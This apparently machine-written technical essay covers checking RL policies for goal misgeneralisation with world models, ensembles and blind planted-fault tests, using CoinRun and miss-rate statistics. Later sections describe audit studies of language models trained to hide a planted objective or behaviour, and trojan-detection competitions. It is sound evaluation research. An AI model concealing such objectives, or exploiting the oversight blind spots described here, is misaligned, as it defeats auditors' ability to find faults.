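Suppose a tester has five reward predictors for CoinRun, trained from different starting weights, and the policy runs past the coin to the end of the level. A predictor that learned to reward touching the coin gives this run a low score, and one that learned to reward reaching the end gives it a high score. How the five predictors score the run depends on how often training produces each kind.

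| Chance that a predictor learns "coin touched" | All five score it as a failure | They disagree | All five score it as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| 10% | under 0.01% | 41% | 59% |
| 1% | under 0.01% | 5% | 95% |

The last column is the difficulty function for this situation raised to the fifth power. When the two accounts are equally likely, an ensemble is an excellent check. When nearly every training run ends with the same wrong account, all five predictors are confidently wrong together, and doubling their number hardly helps. If each predictor has a 1% chance of learning "coin touched", ten predictors would still all be wrong 90% of the time.

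The same can happen to the predicted images. If no demonstration shows a book falling, five world models trained on those demonstrations may all predict that the lower book will slide out neatly. And if all five use one encoder that represents a misplaced coin as if it were at the end wall, they all start from the same ordinary level, so the coin's actual position can't make their predictions differ.

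### How well disagreement tracks error

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tested how well an ensemble's uncertainty tracks a world model's error when a policy has exploited the model. They trained policies inside world models with no penalty and chose those whose predicted rewards most exceeded their real ones. They then replayed each predicted step in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, to measure the error. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the rank correlation between the ensemble's uncertainty and the true error was 0.61, compared with 0.82 on recordings from other policies. For a hopping robot, it was 0.79 in both tests. They found that an ensemble's uncertainty can be very low in situations far from its training data.

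Those models predicted a short list of positions and speeds. The recent evidence is less encouraging for models that work from images. Khan and Šiljak trained three predictors on the DINOv2 features and used them to predict one step ahead on 200 pairs of rollouts. The rollouts in each pair were identical until the researchers changed something in one of them. The table shows how much each quantity grew or shrank as a result.

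| Change | Error in the block's predicted position | Mismatch with the next real frame | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 2.08 | × 0.77 |
| Higher friction | × 1.45 | × 1.30 | × 1.07 |
| Sudden shove | × 11.2 | × 5.08 | × 1.00 |

The predictors could not anticipate the shove, but two steps later, when the displaced block was in full view, disagreement had fallen to 0.74 times its normal level. A change in lighting, which does not affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any of the physical changes.

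Khan and Šiljak traced the problem to the predictors making little use of visible motion. When they replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removes all visible motion, the error changed by only a few percent, even on the slippery floor. In training, the block moved only while the arm was pushing it and friction never varied, so using the block's own motion would have done little to reduce the predictors' error. They argue that a more diverse ensemble would not fix the problem, because no member represents what changed.

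They didn't test a more diverse ensemble, and they studied only one task. They trained their three predictors for only about 5% as many steps as the published model, though the published model also ignored the block's motion. The mismatch with the next real frame responded to every change in the table, but it can't be computed in an imagined rollout, which has no next real frame to compare against.

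Disagreement also tracks error less closely as rollouts get longer. In the same study, with no change to the physics, the rank correlation between disagreement and position error fell from 0.56 after one step to 0.22 after 15. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) started rollouts from unfamiliar states in the kind of world model that the Dreamer systems use. Disagreement began high but soon fell to the level seen in familiar states, while the error in the robot's predicted position kept growing. The rollouts had apparently drifted back towards situations well covered by the training data. The models also systematically overestimated reward.

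An edited scene with a misplaced coin is this kind of unfamiliar start. Disagreement may give a warning there only in the first few steps, if at all, and averaging over the whole rollout could hide it. Some models behave differently. In Khan and Šiljak's experiments, disagreement kept rising for 50 steps but became less informative.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) found a similar limit with five predictors on one DINOv2 backbone. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when the actions resembled those of a trained policy and 0.03 when they were random. In tests of other models that mixed familiar and unfamiliar conditions, the correlation was 0.78 for TD-MPC2 and 0.42 for LeWorldModel, which learns to predict video without any reward. Combining disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data lowered both correlations slightly.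 So high disagreement is a good reason to examine a rollout, but low disagreement is weak evidence that the rollout is right.

The planning experiments by Kim and colleagues allow a rough comparison between adding networks and adding data. Across four tasks where only 0.5% of the clips showed unusual actions, a single world model had an average regret of 0.69. Adding 300 clips where support was missing reduced this to 0.44. Planning cautiously with ten world models that had the same extra clips gave 0.43.

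### Different architectures

Changing only the starting weights makes the checker slightly different. Using another family of networks is a bigger change, but different families often prefer the same shortcut. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built training sets in which several cues predicted the label perfectly. For instance, every image of one class might show a small blue triangle, so a network could learn the size, the colour or the shape. They then separated the cues to see which one the network had learned.

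Scimeca and colleagues trained a plain feed-forward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, each from ten random starts. All three relied on colour far more than on any other cue. When the researchers left colour out, the networks relied on scale instead. On photographs of faces, all three relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. The researchers attribute this shared order to simplicity, since far more settings of a network's weights produce a simple rule than a complicated one.

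These were image classifiers, but the result fits Langosco and colleagues' maze experiment, where a policy trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line. If the policy learned a shortcut because the shortcut was simple, a reward predictor with another architecture may well learn it too. This is less of a worry for a network that has to predict every pixel.

Later work mostly finds that changing the architecture reduces shared errors without removing them. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that errors were positively correlated across all the models it compared, and that similar architectures made similar errors. When the models shared features that predicted the outcome very well, the differences between architectures became negligible. The coin at the end wall is an extreme case of such a feature.

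Language models show the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that nearly every pair of models, when both were wrong, gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Models agreed more often when they shared a developer or base architecture, and when they were more accurate. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found lower error correlations between model families than within them, but concluded that "family diversity barely reduces shared error", partly because accuracy also affects how much error models share. The seven world models in WorldFailBench nearly always erred in the same direction.

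A developer can test candidate architectures for reliance on shortcuts before choosing one. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) trains several kinds of network on images with an added shortcut, then compares their accuracy on test images with and without it. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) tests networks on images where the cues conflict, because a test set that preserves the shortcut can't show which networks rely on it. For CoinRun, a developer would score each candidate reward predictor on levels where the character reaches the end without the coin.

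### Different training objectives

Changing what a network learns to do seems to help more than changing its architecture. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 image classifiers with an ordinary one. For each pair, it counted the images that exactly one model classified correctly, so a higher count means less overlap in their errors. The count was lowest for models that differed only in their starting weights. It was progressively higher for models that differed in training settings, architecture, training objective and training data, in that order.

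The study's best-known result came from averaging the outputs of a standard classifier with 76.5% accuracy and ALIGN, a model with 75.5% accuracy. Together they reached 83.4%. But ALIGN was trained on a different and much larger dataset as well as with a different objective, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. Only two of the 82 models used a different objective with the same data.

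World models with different objectives can still share a weakness. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compared DreamerV3, which learns to reconstruct images and predict reward, with TD-MPC2, which predicts reward but doesn't reconstruct images, and LeWorldModel, which does neither. When trained from images, all three represented positions much more accurately than velocities. This weakness comes partly from the input, because a single image doesn't show velocity. Giving TD-MPC2 the true velocities raised its ten-step match on CartPole from 30% to 81%. An extra sensor may therefore help a checker more than a different objective would.

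Even so, the models can fail in different ways. Vakalis measured how well two world models predicted the effect of a changed action on a simulated running robot. LeWorldModel exaggerated the effect on speed and largely got its direction wrong, which was worse than predicting no effect. The DINOv2 predictors gave effects that were too close to zero. Underestimating the effect is the more worrying error for a checker because it makes a harmful action look harmless. Comparing the two models' predictions might reveal such cases, though nobody seems to have tried it on a faulty policy.

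Reward-prediction error is a poor guide when choosing between such models. Vakalis found that it stayed low and nearly constant across five sizes of TD-MPC2. The largest model was among the best at predicting reward but the worst at predicting how actions would affect the robot.

### Forcing the networks to disagree

If networks tend to learn the same account, a developer can train them to learn different ones. One method, DivDis, trains a single network with several output heads. With two heads $f_1$ and $f_2$, the training loss has roughly the form

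$$L_D(f_1) + L_D(f_2) + \lambda\, I_U(f_1; f_2),$$

where $L_D$ is the ordinary loss on the training data and $I_U$ is the mutual information between the heads' predictions on a second, unlabelled dataset $U$. Mutual information is zero when one prediction gives no information about the other.

DivDis needs $U$ to include examples in which "coin touched" and "end reached" don't coincide, although nobody has to label them. If $U$ contains only ordinary CoinRun levels, the two always coincide, so two accurate heads must give the same predictions. If half of those examples earn a reward, the heads' mutual information is 1 bit and can't be reduced without making one of them wrong. If $U$ instead contains equal numbers of examples with only the coin touched, only the end reached, both and neither, a head that learned "coin touched" and one that learned "end reached" have a mutual information of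 zero, so the training favours that pair.

Another approach, by Teney and colleagues, penalizes networks whose outputs depend on the input in similar ways. This pushes them to use different features, but two networks could satisfy the penalty by using different parts of the end wall.

Armstrong and colleagues tried forced diversity on the coin problem in their paper *CoinRun*. They started with a policy trained in the usual way, with the coin always at the end of the level. Their system, ACE, then explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by running right, and saved images from the first 50 time steps without receiving any reward. It compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin.

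A person then looked at one high-scoring image for each of the two functions and chose the function for the coin. This choice was the only human feedback. The policy trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function as its reward. A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and trained on the average of the two functions. The table compares how both versions, the standard policy, and a simple rule perform on levels with moved coins.

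| Policy | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple rule that always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard policy | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both reward functions | 65.4% |
| ACE, with the human choice | 71.7% |

The final policy turned back for coins that the standard policy left behind, so it seems to have learned a different goal, but it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The method also relies partly on new data, since it uses unlabelled images from the new situations and further practice in them. The standard policy had no such practice, which may explain some of the gain. The algorithm that produces the two functions is proprietary, so it is hard to judge how well it would work on another task.

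A checker could use both reward functions without anyone choosing between them. If the policy runs past the coin, one function scores the rollout as a success and the other as a failure, so the tester sends it to a person. The unlabelled examples could be edited pictures, such as recorded frames with one object moved or recoloured. The tester wouldn't need to know in advance which edit matters, but the edits would have to include one that moves the coin. This method produces false alarms, because many differences between the two functions will concern things that don't matter.

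### Knowledge from outside the training data

All these checkers learn the task from the same recordings, whereas a physics simulator uses laws of motion that people wrote by hand. A tester can load the states and actions of an imagined rollout into the simulator and compare what happens next, as Lu and colleagues did with MuJoCo. If the world model shows a book sliding out neatly from under another, the simulator can show a book falling. If the world model generates video, someone first has to estimate the objects' positions and weights from the footage, and any mistake carries over into the simulation.

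Simulators also contain errors. Khan and Šiljak found that the Push-T simulator had applied its friction setting to the wrong kind of object, so the arm and the block had always touched without friction. A world model trained on data from that simulator would learn the error, and checking the model against the same simulator would make the error look correct. The simulator is an independent source only if the training data came from somewhere else. It also can't show whether the policy has the right goal, because a character that runs past a coin still obeys the laws of physics.

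A hand-written test for "coin touched", like the event check described earlier, checks the goal directly, so the shortcut "end reached" can no longer affect the score. In an imagined rollout, however, the test relies on estimated positions. In Khan and Šiljak's experiments, the network that estimated the position of a T-shaped block was off by about 2 pixels on recorded data and by 17 pixels after 50 imagined steps. The block's arms were 30 pixels thick, so an error that large would make a test of whether two objects touched unreliable. The test also leaves the world model's own errors in place and covers only the events that someone thought to write down.

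A person watching the rollout can notice events that nobody wrote down, such as a robot reaching for a banana when the instruction mentions a brush. People also know what the task is for, information that the CoinRun levels lack. But a person sees only what the world model generates, and convincing images can be misleading. In Kim and colleagues' table-top task, the standard world model's videos were more realistic than those of the corrected models on a common measure of video quality, yet decisions based on it had about three times as much regret. A reviewer should therefore compare some of the videos with real runs instead of trusting the ones that look best.

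## Measuring the miss rate on known failures

A developer can estimate a checker's miss rate by testing it on policies with a known fault. CoinRun suits this well because a developer can produce faulty policies on demand. When Langosco and colleagues trained on levels where the coin was always at the end, policies with several different random starting weights learned the same wrong goal. Training on levels with randomly placed coins gives sound policies for comparison.

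The test has four steps:

1. The developer builds a training set with a misleading coincidence, such as the coin beside the end wall, and trains a policy and a world model on it. A second policy learns from levels that break the coincidence.
2. Both policies play the real game with the coin moved, to confirm that the first has the fault and the second doesn't.
3. Testers who don't know which policy is which search for faults in the world model, then pass or reject each policy.
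4. The developer repeats this with other coincidences and counts the faulty policies that pass (misses) and the sound ones that the testers reject (false alarms).

The world model has to be trained on the same data as the faulty policy, because the real checker shares training data with the real policy. A world model trained on other levels might easily expose the planted fault, but that would be little evidence of how well the real checker works.

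Confirming the fault requires testing the policy on many levels, because a policy that ignores the coin may still run into it by accident. Langosco and colleagues counted a goal failure only when the character missed the coin and reached the end of the level, not when it died or got stuck.

This test counts policies, whereas the miss rate in the earlier calculations counts individual failures. A search can overlook most of a policy's failures and still catch the policy by finding just one. The count of policies is more useful for interpreting a search that found no failures, while the count of failures is more useful for estimating how many will go undetected in use. To count missed failures, the developer starts a rollout in the world model from each level where the policy really failed and checks whether the failure appears.

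*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a blind test of this kind on a language model. One team trained the model to pursue a hidden objective and not to reveal it, and other teams then tried to find the objective. Several succeeded, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

People can't repeat such a game once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an AI agent, which starts each investigation afresh. The agent examined 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Because every model had a planted behaviour, the success rates don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The CoinRun test includes sound policies so that it can measure false alarms too.

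### How many trials

Suppose the true miss rate is $m$ and the trials are independent. The chance of no misses in $n$ trials is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% limit on the miss rate:

$$m_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the $3/n$ rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided that $n$ is above 30. With 60 trials and no misses, the limit is 5% (4.9% by the exact formula). If the checker really missed 5% of faulty policies, it would get through 60 trials without a miss less than 5% of the time.

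If there are any misses, the limit is the miss rate that would give a 5% chance of seeing that many or fewer. The table gives exact values.

| Misses | 20 trials | 60 trials | 300 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 21.6% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 34.4% | 12.4% | 2.6% |

Suppose a developer tests the check on 60 faulty and 60 sound policies, and it passes three of the faulty ones and rejects nine of the sound ones. The best estimate of the miss rate is 5%, but the data is compatible with a rate as high as about 12%, so the developer can't claim that the miss rate is below 5%. The false-alarm rate is about 15%.

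Sixty trials are feasible in CoinRun, but a developer might manage only ten for a large robot policy. Even with no misses in those ten, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate would be 26%.

If retraining isn't possible, the developer can instead take a random sample of the situations that passed the check and run them in reality. In its safety tests, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* rebuilt scenes where the simulated robot had behaved unsafely. Rebuilding 60 randomly chosen scenes where the robot had seemed safe, and finding no unsafe behaviour in any of them, would support the claim that fewer than 5% of the passed scenes are unsafe. But it would be weak evidence about the miss rate. If a policy fails in only 1% of scenes, a sample of 60 would contain no failures 55% of the time, even if the check missed every failure.

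### Why the real miss rate may be higher

Someone has to think of a fault before planting it. A developer who plants a misplaced coin will probably also remember to move the coin in the search, so the test measures the search on faults it is suited to find. It reveals little about how well the search finds coincidences that nobody has noticed.

Planted faults can also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that theirs came from narrow extra training and may leave clearer traces than faults that develop during ordinary training. Detection also depended heavily on how the fault was planted. Averaged over its tools, the agent identified the behaviour in 51.3% of investigations when the model had learned it from documents describing it, but in only 22.2% when the model had learned it from demonstrations and had been trained more strongly against confessing.

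*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a similar problem in medicine and warns against testing a diagnostic method on the sickest patients and the healthiest controls. It cites a review of 184 studies in which designs that recruited patients and controls separately tended to overestimate performance threefold. In CoinRun, policies trained with the coin always at the end correspond to the sickest patients. A better test would include milder cases, such as policies trained with the coin elsewhere in a few levels, which skip it less often.

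Repeated trials of one policy are not independent. Suppose that a developer tests six faulty policies on ten levels each and the check reveals all 60 failures. If the results for each policy always agree, there are really only six trials, and the limit is 39% instead of 5%. More generally, with $k$ trials per policy and a correlation $\rho$ between them, $n$ trials are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

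With $\rho = 0.5$, the 60 trials are worth about 11, and the limit is about 24%.

Training the policies from different starting weights solves only part of the problem. Sixty policies that all learned from levels with the coin at the end probably share one fault. Testing the check on them measures how reliably it finds that fault, but not how well it finds others. Similarly, Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on each of 56 models, which makes 896 investigations per set of tools but covers only 14 behaviours. For a claim about faults in general, the developer should use the number of different coincidences as the sample size, rather than the number of policies or investigations.

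Tuning the checker on the planted faults makes the estimated miss rate too low. If 20 versions of a checker each miss 10% of faults, each version has a 4% chance of catching all 30 planted faults. If the versions' misses are unrelated, there is a 58% chance that at least one version catches all 30, and a developer who picks that version would report no misses.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen even in a well-designed test. It describes a programme run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, in which teams competed to detect trojans, which are planted behaviours set off by a particular trigger. The organisers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. They published some for training and kept others hidden, then ran the teams' detectors on the hidden models without network access. In one round, a leading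 team's early detectors did very well on the published models but poorly on the hidden ones. Its next detector did better on the hidden models, though worse on the published ones.

Detectors that worked on one round of image classifiers often did poorly on models from other rounds. False alarms were also a major problem, because detectors flagged ordinary classification errors as trojans. A world model's glitches could mislead testers in the same way.

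A developer can avoid the tuning problem by using one set of coincidences to improve the check and another, unseen set to measure it. Splitting one coincidence between the two sets isn't enough. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 models for developing their tools, but the remaining models included others with the same behaviours, and the published results also include some of the 12. Each time the developer makes a change based on the final results, they need new faults for the next measurement.

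### Failures too rare to count

A developer could avoid planting faults by showing that the policy and the world model fail independently, but Butler and Finelli (1991) argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment can show this when failures have to be extremely rare. They were writing about software that controls systems such as aircraft or nuclear reactors, where the limit can be as strict as one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A program that just met this limit would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

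Developers hoped N-version programming would let them avoid measuring the whole system's failure rate directly, because each version fails often enough for its own rate to be measured. But if they can't assume that versions fail independently, they have to measure how often two versions fail together, which takes as much testing as measuring the whole system.

Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the versions were independent. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can refute independence when failures are fairly common, but they can't establish it for systems that almost never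 fail.

The planted-failure test avoids some of this difficulty because it measures the miss rate directly and doesn't need independence. Suppose a developer wants to show that undetected failures occur in fewer than one situation in 100,000. Showing this directly would take about 300,000 real trials without an undetected failure. The developer could instead run 15,000 real trials without any failure, which would put the policy's failure rate below one in 5,000, and 60 planted failures without a miss, which would put the miss rate below 5%. Multiplying the two limits gives one in 100,000. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined claim has at least 90% confidence instead of 95%.

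However, this calculation assumes that the check misses natural failures as often as planted ones. The policy's natural failures are too rare for the developer to test that assumption. Planting failures reduces the number of trials needed but makes the result depend on how realistic the planted failures are.

### Choosing between policies

A developer can use a world model to compare two policies or to check whether a particular policy has a hidden fault. A world model that does well at the first task may still do badly at the second, because errors that affect both policies can cancel out in the comparison.

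Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, work out when this happens. Let $J$ be a policy's real average return, $\hat J$ the world model's prediction and $e = J - \hat J$ the error. For policies A and B,

$$J_A - J_B = (\hat J_A - \hat J_B) + (e_A - e_B).$$

If the real returns are 100 and 80 and the world model predicts 70 and 50, each prediction is wrong by 30, but the predicted difference of 20 is correct. Only the difference between the two errors can change the ranking.

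To test this, Ariq and Ahmad trained 45 policies on each of two simulated robot tasks, running (cheetah-run) and walking (walker-walk). For each task, they ran three training algorithms from three random starts each and took five checkpoints per run. They ranked the policies twice, by their average return in a world model and by their return in 50 episodes in the simulator that the world model had learned to imitate.

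Kendall's tau between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.962 on cheetah-run and 0.800 on walker-walk. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so the world model put about 98% and 90% of the pairs in the right order. For policies from the same walker-walk training run, the error in the predicted difference was about 11% of the two separate errors combined. It was 67% on cheetah-run, where much less of the error cancelled but the ranking was more accurate.

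Ariq and Ahmad also hoped that shared errors would reduce the number of real episodes needed to check a ranking, but they hardly helped. If two policies start from the same situation and the world model makes similar errors on both, subtracting one error from the other should remove much of the random variation. But the errors had an average correlation of only 0.007 on cheetah-run and 0.090 on walker-walk, and pairing the episodes changed the spread of the differences by less than 3%. The researchers attribute this to the two policies soon moving differently, which leads the world model to make different errors on each. With eight real checks, their method could certify a best policy in 13.2% of cases on cheetah-run and never on walker-walk.

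This cancellation does not help find a hidden fault in a single policy, because there is no second error to subtract. Suppose every candidate policy for CoinRun ignores the coin, and the world model always moves the coin back to the end wall. The model can still rank the candidates correctly by how often they survive, but the top-ranked policy that the developer deploys will also ignore the coin.

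The ranking can also fail if one candidate does go for the coin. The world model shows both kinds of policy collecting a coin at the end wall, so it greatly overrates the faulty ones but rates the sound one about right, and the errors no longer cancel when the policies are compared.

Ariq and Ahmad found a fault that a world model didn't show. They took ten policies per task and trained them further inside the world model. One cheetah-run policy's real return fell from 328.8 to 150.0, while its predicted return barely changed, from 371.6 to 372.9.

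Zhang and colleagues similarly found that a world model can be better at ranking policies than at locating their failures. In RoboTwin, the world model that best tracked success rates had a correlation of 0.597 with the simulator on those rates, but only 0.052 on how often each policy failed at each stage of a task. Repeated simulator runs reached a correlation of 0.903 on the stage-by-stage comparison.

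### What to write after a clean search

A report of a clean result should show what the search could have found. Here is an invented example for a CoinRun policy, using the test results from the worked case above.

The policy played 2,000 rollouts of up to 500 steps in the world model, starting from 500 recorded first frames. The testers had edited 400 of these frames to change the position or colour of the coin or the objects beside it. They discarded 60 rollouts in which the first decoded frame didn't match the edited picture, and in the other 1,940 they never saw the character pass a reachable coin. The world model learned from the policy's own training trajectories, where 5% of the levels had a misplaced coin, but all the coins were yellow and no level had more than one. The data therefore doesn't determine what either system will do with a coin of another colour or with two coins. To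 estimate the miss rate, the testers ran a blind test of the same search procedure on 60 policies with planted faults and 60 sound ones. Each faulty policy had a different planted coincidence involving the coin's position, its colour or the objects beside it, and nobody had used these policies to develop the search. The testers approved 3 of the faulty policies, an estimated miss rate of 5% with an upper 95% limit of 12%, and rejected 9 of the sound ones. The search therefore provides evidence that the policy has no fault of the kinds planted in the test. It provides little evidence about other kinds, including faults that involve two coins or appear only after 500 steps, and it doesn't estimate how often the policy will fail in use.

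How much confidence the reader should gain depends on how likely a fault was beforehand. Suppose the reader thought there was a 20% chance that the policy had a fault of one of the planted kinds. A faulty policy passes 5% of the time and a sound one 85% of the time, so after a clean search the chance is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.05}{0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.85} \approx 1.4\%.$$

If the miss rate were 12.4%, its upper limit, the chance that a policy is faulty after a clean search would be 3.5%. If faulty policies passed 85% of the time, as sound ones do, a clean search would leave that chance unchanged at 20%.

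*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that putting only the upper limit into such calculations can backfire, though it may seem cautious. Suppose one checker has missed none of 10 planted faults and another has missed 8 of 60. Their upper limits are 26% and 23%, so a developer who compares limits will choose the second, even though the first is probably better. The report should therefore give the counts as well as the limit, so that readers can calculate for themselves.
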